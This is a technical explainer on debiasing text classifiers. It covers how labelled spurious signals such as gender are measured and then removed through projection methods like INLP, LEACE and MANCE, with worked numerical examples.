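# Removing a labelled spurious signal from text classifiers by projection or reweighting, and how this compares with editing features

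## What a labelled spurious signal is and how debiasing is measured

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. It learns from labelled examples and picks up anything in the text that helps predict the label, whether or not it has much to do with the task. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their online biographies, and most of the nurses in the training data are women while most of the professors are men. The words "she" and "her" then predict the occupation quite well. The classifier can classify most of these people correctly by detecting gender and ignoring their work, but it will then misclassify male nurses and female professors.

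Researchers call such a cue a spurious signal, or a shortcut, and debiasing means trying to stop the classifier from relying on it. When the shortcut is labelled, for example by recording whether each biography describes a man or a woman, debiasing methods can use these labels to project the signal out of the classifier's internal representation or to reweight the training examples until the signal stops predicting the answer. A newer alternative edits the model's internal features one by one.

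### Labels, signals and why ordinary training likes shortcuts

The target label, y, is the answer the classifier should give. The spurious signal, z, is a property of the input that predicts y in the training data but is not what the task is about. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system for finding shortcuts automatically, gives a formula for the statistical half of this definition: an attribute value a and a label y form a spurious correlation when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data. This formula also covers legitimate evidence, such as the word "dissertation", which changes the probability that a biography belongs to a professor. Gender is spurious here because of how people have defined the task, which can't be determined by counting words in the training set. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that unintended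 signals are a problem because they are unintended, regardless of how well they predict the label.

In most current text classifiers, a language model first turns the text into a vector of numbers x, called the representation or embedding, and a small classifier then maps x to y. For example, Marks and colleagues average the second-to-last layer's vectors from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, over the whole biography and fit a logistic regression to the result, leaving the language model frozen. A probe is the same kind of small classifier, trained to predict one property, such as gender, from x.

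The standard training recipe is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example counts the same, so common kinds of example dominate. A made-up training population of 1,000 biographies shows what follows from that:

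| | Male (z = 0) | Female (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor (y = 0) | 450 | 50 |
| Nurse (y = 1) | 50 | 450 |

The signal agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90%. Each variable is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, so each has variance 0.25. Their covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the correlation is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

The rule "woman, therefore nurse" gets 90% of this population right. If the clues about a person's work gave the right profession only 88% of the time, and ERM had to choose between the two rules, it would choose gender. A real classifier will combine them. Learning that a biography describes a woman multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If a female professor's described work favours "professor" by 5 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 5 for "nurse", and the classifier mislabels her. Provided the work clues carry the same evidence for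 both sexes, 64% of the people in this population with such a biography are nurses, so "nurse" is the better prediction. The optimisation has worked as intended, but average performance is a poor stand-in for what people want from the classifier.

### Groups, and data that can tell the two apart

A group is one combination of target label and spurious signal, so each of the four cells in the table is a group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form groups this way in general, one for each pairing of a signal value with a label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

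$$\min_{y,z} \; P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, z)$$

where ŷ is the classifier's answer. The pure gender rule scores 90% on average over the made-up population and 0% on its worst group, since it misclassifies every male nurse and every female professor.

If the 100 exceptions are replaced so that the population has 500 male professors and 500 female nurses, the correlation rises to 1 and two groups are empty. "Nurse" and "woman" now pick out the same biographies, so any loss computed from these labels is the same for a classifier that detects nurses and one that detects women. Recording gender doesn't help, because the column for z is a copy of the column for y. This population lacks disambiguating data, which are labelled examples in which the spurious signal and the target label do not always agree. The original 1,000 biographies are disambiguating data because they include the 100 exceptions.

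Marks and colleagues tested the extreme case on real biographies. They trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, its answer matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%. The first two figures imply that it was about 99% correct when gender matched profession as in training, and about 24% correct otherwise. The same kind of classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% accuracy on profession and 91.9% on its worst group. The language model was frozen in both cases, so its representation already contained the information about profession, but the labels in the biased training set didn't distinguish profession from gender.

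How much anyone knows about z varies, and the available remedies vary with it.

- z labelled on the training data. Each training example comes with its signal as well as its label. Sagawa and colleagues work in this setting, and they do not need z at test time. In the made-up population, one would know exactly which 50 biographies belong to male nurses and could give them more weight.
- z labelled only on other data. The training set carries professions, and a separate collection carries genders. The separate collection is enough to train a gender probe. If it also carries professions and includes some male nurses, one can use it to measure group accuracies or to retrain the classifier's last layer.
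- z not labelled at all. Somebody has to guess the groups or do without them. Earlier methods, as Ravuru and Srivastava describe them, infer groups from the model's errors or from clusters in its representations. Their own system has a language model propose surface patterns as small true-or-false programs, which it then runs over the training set to produce group labels.

Having labels for z is different from having disambiguating data. Every biography in the extreme population can have a gender label even though none is a disambiguating example. The original population still contains its 100 exceptions without gender labels. Marks and colleagues argue that nearly all earlier work on spurious signals relies on disambiguating data, including methods that use no group labels. That seems right for methods that look for a model's mistakes, because a shortcut that never fails in the training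 data leaves no mistakes to find.

### The test beds

The nurse and professor example comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Professors are the most frequent (118,400 biographies) and rappers the least (1,406). The researchers removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest. They took a binary gender label from the pronouns, which they acknowledge is a simplification. About 65% of the biographies are for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

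Their simplest classifier, whose only input was which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones, and these percentages are group accuracies. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". This shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but large gaps remained for some occupations.

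CivilComments-WILDS, part of the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark collection, is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers had already shown high false positive rates on words like "gay". The dataset has 450,000 comments, about 269,000 of them for training, with labels for toxicity and for eight identities. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the scoring method, which splits the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16. Unlike the four cells of the nurse and professor table, these groups can overlap, because a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups. They also leave out comments that mention no identity.

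MultiNLI (MNLI) is a test of natural language inference. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote much of the text, and their contradictions contain a lot of negation. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it. Sagawa and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Their training set has 206,175 pairs, of which 1,521 (under 1%) are in the smallest group, entailment with a negation word.

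Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is another shortcut in MultiNLI for predicting "entailment". HANS, the challenge set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), consists of new sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In an invented example, the premise is "The judge thanked the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the judge", which the premise does not entail. Researchers usually train on MultiNLI and use HANS only for testing. A classifier that equates overlap with entailment will predict "entailment" for every HANS pair.

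### What the scores can and cannot show

Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test set. The pure gender rule scores 90% on a test set that matches the made-up population and 50% on a balanced one. Most test sets have the same mix as their training set, so a shortcut that helps in training also raises test accuracy. In the CivilComments comparison in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, ERM has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. A high average on a skewed test set is therefore weak evidence about whether a classifier uses a shortcut.

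Worst-group accuracy is better, but only on data the classifier has not seen. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI with ERM until it fitted the training data, it got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. On the test set, it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often tiny. With 50 male nurses in a test set and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also tends to make the score too low. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this by moving half of the MultiNLI examples they had into validation and test sets.

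Worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether a model uses the spurious signal. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* takes good worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to imply that the model does not tend to use identity as a sign of toxicity. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural classifier still put weight on the word "women" for some occupations with little or no gap between men and women. A group may also score badly because its texts are hard or its labels are wrong, even if the model does not use the signal. The score covers only the labelled signal, z, so a classifier with equal accuracy for men and women may still rely on an unlabelled cue.

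A probe measures whether z is still present in the representation, but its accuracy is misleading if z correlates with y in the probe's test data. If a representation of the made-up population recorded only a person's profession, a probe could still predict gender correctly 90% of the time by predicting "woman" for every nurse. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem when they checked whether their deletions had removed gender from the text. They trained gender classifiers on 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but the classifiers scored 65.5% and 68.2%, so a good deal of gender information had survived in words like "husband" and "mother".

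Even when a linear probe performs at chance, a more flexible probe might still detect the signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that researchers settled on blocking linear classifiers because it was more tractable, after earlier attempts at fuller removal had failed.

A classifier may also ignore a signal that is present in its representation, so measuring use requires changing the signal and checking whether the output changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other explicit gender words, such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the type of classifier. This probably understates the reliance on gender, because the swap did not change "husband" or "mother". Ravuru and Srivastava use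 a language model to make small edits that remove a suspected pattern while keeping the meaning, and they count the pattern as exploited only if the probability of the associated label then falls. They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI. Despite this shared training data, BERT exploited nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa six, and the contradiction cues that affected BERT's answers had no such effect on RoBERTa.

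## Projecting the signal out of the representation

Deleting gendered words from the biographies had still left gender predictable, so researchers tried removing gender from the representation x instead. A linear probe for gender multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Editing x so that this total is the same for every biography makes the probe unable to distinguish gender, but x may still contain much of its information about the person's work.

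These concept erasure methods need z labels for the texts used to fit the edit, but not for new texts. The language model stays frozen, and the edit changes its representations before the classifier uses them to predict y.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, made this edit over and over. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes a set of vectors with their z labels. When z has two values, it works as follows:

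1. Train a linear probe to predict z from the current vectors. Call its weights w.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of w, which contains all the vectors whose weighted total is zero:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\, w$$

3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. If it beats always guessing the more common value of z, go back to step 2 with the new weights. Otherwise stop.

The output is one matrix, P, which combines the projections from all the rounds. Each round removes one dimension.

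One round is usually too few because many directions carry some of the signal. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this on GloVe, an older set of single-word vectors. A linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", lowered its accuracy only to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

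"Null It Out" debiases a whole classifier by training it normally, fitting INLP on the vectors that enter its last layer, and then retraining only that layer on the projected vectors. The paper measures the true positive rate gap on Bias in Bios. For each occupation, the gap is the share of women in it whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men, and the paper reports the root mean square over the 28 occupations. With frozen BERT vectors, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. With plain word counts as the representation, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

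The 2020 experiments used 300 probes for BERT, whose vectors have only 768 dimensions, so it's not surprising that the projection also removed some information about occupations. The results now serve mainly as a baseline for methods that remove less information.

### Fewer directions

INLP is greedy. Each round removes whatever direction its latest probe happens to use, with no regard for how many rounds will follow. RLACE, a 2022 method from an overlapping group of researchers, fixes the number of directions k in advance and optimises all of them together. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor that tries to recover z and a transformation of limited rank that tries to prevent this. In symbols, with ℓ for the probe's loss:

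$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \; \min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^\top P x,\, z)\big]$$

Here 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove k directions. The inner minimum is the loss of the best probe for a given P, and the outer maximum picks the P that makes this loss as large as possible. For some losses the solution has a closed form. For others, one alternates gradient steps on w and P, in principle until changing w alone cannot lower the loss and changing P alone cannot raise it, and the output is again a single projection matrix.

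Two other methods, mean projection and Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), do without probes. They start from the covariance between the representation and the signal. If z is 0 or 1, a share p of the texts has z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two kinds of text, then

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so the covariance points from one average to the other. Mean projection removes the component of x along μ₁ − μ₀. SAL removes the leading singular vectors of Σ_xz, the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of x and each value of z. For a two-valued signal these come to the same thing:

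$$x' = x - \frac{\sigma^\top x}{\sigma^\top \sigma}\, \sigma$$

This has the same form as the INLP step, with σ in place of w. Mean projection needs no stopping rule, though, because one projection makes the two averages equal and leaves no difference for a second round to remove.

### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) call z linearly guarded when no linear predictor of z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy. They proved that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of z, or equivalently, when Σ_xz = 0.

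One half of the proof assumes that the average representation is the same for women and men. Any linear score then also has the same average in both groups. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that each group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore never increases the average loss, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess.

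The other half shows that unequal averages always leave something to exploit. Take logistic regression with a two-valued signal, and start from the best constant guess, which assigns everyone the probability p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$$

If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

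From here the condition on an eraser follows in one line. Suppose the edit is affine, r(x) = Px + b. Covariance ignores the constant b and passes through the matrix, so Cov(r(x), z) = PΣ_xz. The edit guards z if and only if

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$$

A great many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes x least, meaning that it minimises the mean squared distance between r(x) and x. Its formula is

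$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

where Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of x and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse, if there is one). Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and multiplies by W. This step, known as whitening, stretches and squeezes the data until all directions have equal variance and no correlation with each other. The matrix P_{WΣ_xz} then picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with z, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the result is what LEACE subtracts from x.

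For a two-valued signal and an invertible Σ_xx, this simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top (x - \mathbb{E}[x])}{w^\top \sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad w = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\sigma$$

The vector w now holds the weights of the least-squares probe for z. INLP uses a probe's weights both to measure how much of the signal a text contains and to set the direction of the subtraction. Mean projection uses σ for both. LEACE measures with w and subtracts along σ.

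An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the target subspace, so Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that it does the least harm. This is correct once the target subspace is fixed. But the condition PΣ_xz = 0 only determines what the projection must remove, not where the points land. LEACE uses this freedom and is in general an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant to the subspace they land in.

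LEACE minimises the mean squared change to x under every weighting of the directions at once, including the equal weighting of ordinary distance. An eraser has to replace each coordinate of x with a linear combination of coordinates that has no correlation with z. Finding the closest such combination is a separate least-squares problem for each coordinate, so the solution doesn't depend on how the coordinates are weighted. The same argument works after rotating the axes.

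This edit is the smallest only among affine edits that don't use z. If z is known for each new text, subtracting the part of x that a regression on z explains can give a still smaller edit. A small edit also doesn't guarantee little harm to the task, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) mentions a variant that also preserves the covariance with the task label.

Belrose and colleagues compared three methods for erasing gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. Only LEACE reduced linear probes to chance accuracy with a small change to the vectors. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. In another test, they erased part-of-speech information (18 tags) from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

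They also compared LEACE with SAL by erasing part of speech at every layer of several language models. Both methods guard the tags, so any difference in damage should come from the loss of other information. The prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Their version of SAL also lacks the centring term, so the slanted projection may not explain the whole difference. The slanted projection can also lengthen vectors, and at some layers of some models the values grew out of control until the researchers blended LEACE with SAL.

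### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first, x₁, is the profession (+1 for nurse, −1 for professor), and the second, x₂, is the profession plus the gender (+1 for woman, −1 for man). The four combinations of profession and gender are equally common, so the two are uncorrelated. The numbers come from an abstract example by Belrose and colleagues, to which this report adds the professions.

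The means are zero. The variances are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, with a covariance of 1 between them. Gender has covariance 0 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. So

$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

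The probe computes x₂ − x₁, which is exactly the gender. Since wᵀσ = 1, the LEACE matrix is

$$P = I - \sigma w^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and Pσ = 0, as it should be. The table shows what happens to each group, with mean projection and a single INLP round (using the same w) for comparison.

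| Group | Original x | Mean projection | One INLP round | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Female professor | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Male professor | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mean projection and LEACE both give the male and female members of each profession identical representations while keeping the professions distinct. LEACE moves the representations half as much because it uses x₁ to reconstruct the part of x₂ that is unrelated to gender.

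The INLP round moves the points least, but it leaves a difference between the genders. Women still average 0.5 on each coordinate and men −0.5, and a threshold at −1 classifies three of the four groups correctly. A second round would remove the only direction left, sending every biography to (0, 0) and erasing the profession along with the gender. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is more gradual, but it has the same cause. INLP removes the direction a probe uses, which can differ from the direction that separates the averages.

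The example also shows that the stopping rule can end the procedure too early. A logistic regression trained after the first round would, by symmetry, put its threshold at zero and classify two of the four groups correctly, so its accuracy would suggest that gender had been removed.

### What linear guardedness leaves in place

Linear guardedness concerns the average loss of linear predictors over the whole dataset, and each part of that description leaves a gap.

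A direction that doesn't help a linear classifier reduce its loss can still improve its accuracy. Suppose three women score −1, −1 and 2 along some direction and three men all score 0. Both averages are 0, so ordinary logistic regression gives the direction no weight. Yet the rule "woman if below −0.5" classifies five of the six people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. AUROC measures how often a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

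Guarding a representation over a whole dataset also doesn't ensure that it is guarded within each subset. If female nurses score higher than male nurses along some direction, and female professors score lower than male professors, the differences can cancel in the overall averages. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this problem in 2020 and trained each INLP probe on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen occupation.

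I think the results for LEACE show why this matters for debiasing.

On Bias in Bios, with frozen BERT vectors, erasure cut the true positive rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the improvement therefore depended on not retraining, even though the refitted classifier was still linear and no linear classifier could predict gender from the erased vectors better than a constant guess across the dataset as a whole.

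The best-known limitation of projection is that a nonlinear classifier may still recover z. For example, if women are represented by the values −2 and 2 and men by −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

Published results disagree on how much of the signal survives. Ravfogel and colleagues report that another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on those vectors. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) used the same training and test words and the same type of classifier, and got 94.4% after INLP. Differences in tuning may explain the gap, but either way, one classifier's failure to recover the signal is poor evidence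 that the information is gone.

Nonlinear traces matter less when the classifier's only trainable part is a linear last layer, since that layer can't combine features nonlinearly. They matter a lot if more layers follow. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without ruining the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, x could contain z in encrypted form, and erasing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. People have still tried to defeat the nonlinear probes that someone might realistically train.

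### Erasing for nonlinear classifiers

Iskander and colleagues replaced INLP's linear probe with a small neural network f, whose output is positive for one value of z and negative for the other. Their iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) moves each vector towards the boundary where f is zero and the network is undecided:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\, \nabla f(x)$$

With a linear f, this is exactly the INLP step. With a neural network, the gradient differs from text to text, so each vector moves in its own direction. One then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats until accuracy or a fairness measure on held-out data is acceptable. The output includes all the networks, because every new text has to pass through them in turn, which slows the classifier.

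The test used Bias in Bios with frozen BERT vectors. Leakage is a newly trained neural network's accuracy at predicting gender after the erasure, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender leakage | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.9% | 99.3% | 15.6 |
| INLP | 75.7% | 95.8% | 13.5 |
| RLACE | 79.8% | 98.6% | 13.5 |
| IGBP | 78.8% | 69.7% | 9.9 |

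The linear methods barely affected the neural probe. IGBP did much better and lowered task accuracy by about one point, but the probe still reached 69.7%, well above the chance level of roughly 53.5%. In a tweet sentiment task where the signal was whether the writer used African American English, IGBP reduced leakage from 75.7% to 56.5% and task accuracy from 73.9% to 72.9%.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went back to a single orthogonal projection but asked more of it. LEACE makes the averages of the two groups equal, and their method, LEOPARD, tries to make the entire distributions equal. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

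$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here a and a′ are the projected vectors of two random women, b and b′ are those of two random men, and k is a similarity score that decreases with distance. If the two groups have the same distribution, two women are on average no more alike than a woman and a man, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian k, it is zero only in that case.

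The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. Gradient descent then adjusts a matrix U with r columns to reduce the sum of the MMD and a penalty that keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of unit length. After a set number of passes over the data, the algorithm replaces UUᵀ with the nearest projection matrix. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that this procedure works poorly on strong linear signals, so their better version runs an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

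On Bias in Bios, keeping 150 dimensions reduced gender leakage from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to chance, but occupation accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 reduced both leakage and accuracy to 54.1%. Two earlier nonlinear methods in the same comparison, FaRM and KRaM, had accuracies of 55.6% and 51.4%. Part of the drop in accuracy is probably unavoidable because occupation and gender are correlated in the data. Even so, the 14.5-point drop with 150 dimensions is a large loss for a classifier that somebody wants to use.

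Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, put such damage down to edits that push vectors to places where no real text would put them. They assume that the vectors of natural texts lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that an edit along this surface disturbs other information less. Each round of their July 2026 algorithm, manifold-aware concept erasure (MANCE), edits every vector in three steps:

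1. Find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface near that point.
2. Take the gradient of a neural probe for z and keep only the part that lies along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
3. Remove the vector's component along the resulting direction, but move no further than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

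The algorithm retrains the probe every eight rounds and stops after a fixed number of rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the two groups' covariances.

Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, on three signals (gender, sycophancy and safety), for a total of 39 text settings. For each signal they tracked a control task, such as occupation for gender, and limited how much accuracy it could lose. The table gives the average leakage, in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, and the number of settings at chance out of those that stayed within the limit. Obliviator is a nonlinear method from 2025.

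| Method | Leakage, control loss ≤ 1 point | At chance | Leakage, control loss ≤ 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Gender was the hardest signal to remove. MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models with a limit of one point, and on 12 with a limit of five points. Obliviator reached chance on none of them with either limit. MANCE took about eight minutes on a current GPU for the gender data, while LEACE takes seconds.

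These are the best figures so far for nonlinear erasure on text, but three problems make them slightly less reliable. Avitan and colleagues scored every step of each iterative method on the test set and reported the step with the least leakage, which favours methods with many steps over LEACE, which has one. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about one point, larger than their half-point cutoff for "at chance". The paper also gives inconsistent results for Obliviator, which stays within the one-point limit in 39 settings in one table but only 13 in another.

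Their evidence for the manifold idea itself comes from a version of MANCE++ that ignores the surface. It left 5.7 points of leakage and stayed within the one-point limit in only 20 settings. But this version also replaced the individual step sizes with a single global one, which may explain some of the difference.

The amount of training data for the probes also matters. Avitan and colleagues trained theirs on 7,200 examples per setting, while Iskander and colleagues had about 255,000 biographies to train on. A probe trained on more data might detect gender that counts as erased in the smaller test.

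## What projection destroys when signal and label are correlated

In the worked example for LEACE, the four combinations of profession and gender were equally common, so the eraser could remove gender without affecting profession. Shortcuts arise when the combinations are not equally common. Anything in the representation that encodes profession then also helps predict gender, so an eraser fitted only to gender labels will remove some information about both.

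### When the signal and the label coincide

The extreme case takes one line of algebra. Suppose someone fits an eraser on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that z = y for every text. The representation then has the same covariance with both, Σ_xz = Σ_xy. Any affine edit r(x) = Px + b that guards gender satisfies PΣ_xz = 0, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), y) = P\,\Sigma_{xy} = P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$$

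Zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness, so after the edit no linear classifier can predict profession on these biographies better than a constant guess. This holds for LEACE, SAL, mean projection and any other affine edit that guards gender, because the proof doesn't depend on the choice of P. Nonlinear erasers have the same problem, because the gender labels they learn from are also the profession labels.

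### A constructed example with a correlation of 0.8

Partial correlation does partial damage, and a made-up representation with two numbers shows what kind. Let y be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and let z be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Their correlation is 0.8, as in the made-up population of 1,000 biographies, so they agree in 90% of cases. Each number in the representation is a noisy record of one of them:

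$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = z + \varepsilon_2$$

The two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The covariance of the representation with gender is (0.8, 1). The first entry is positive only because profession predicts gender in this population.

A linear score a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ has covariance 0.8a₁ + a₂ with gender. Guardedness requires this to be zero, so a₂ = −0.8a₁, and up to scale only one score survives the erasure:

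$$s = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2 = y - 0.8\,z + \varepsilon_1 - 0.8\,\varepsilon_2$$

The noise in s has standard deviation 0.5 × √1.64 ≈ 0.64. The average of s is only 0.2y for female nurses and male professors, for whom y equals z, but 1.8y for male nurses and female professors. By symmetry, a refitted classifier will have its threshold at zero. It will then correctly classify Φ(0.2 / 0.64) = 62% of the two groups with y equal to z and Φ(1.8 / 0.64) = 99.8% of the other two, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Its average accuracy is 81% on a test set with equal numbers of all four groups.

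| Classifier | Accuracy where gender matches profession as usual | Accuracy on male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit, no erasure | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Refitted after erasure on the correlated data | 62.3% | 99.8% |
| x₁ alone | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Worst-group accuracy is about 90% without erasure, so erasure has lowered it substantially, and the worst group is now a common combination of profession and gender. The classifier also still uses gender. Without erasure, it gave x₂ about a third of the weight of x₁. Now it gives x₂ a weight of −0.8 relative to x₁, so it counts signs of being a woman as evidence against "nurse". Averaged over the training population, this reversed bias exactly cancels the correlation between profession and gender, as guardedness requires.

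This problem comes from the definition of guardedness more than from any algorithm. A perfect profession score would have a correlation of 0.8 with gender in this population, so guardedness rules it out. The damage also occurs at lower correlations, with the same calculation giving 87% for the common groups at 0.4 and 75% at 0.6.

INLP gives a worse result. If its first probe is the least-squares one, the first round leaves x₁ − 0.33x₂, which still predicts gender correctly for 81% of the training population. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes the only direction left.

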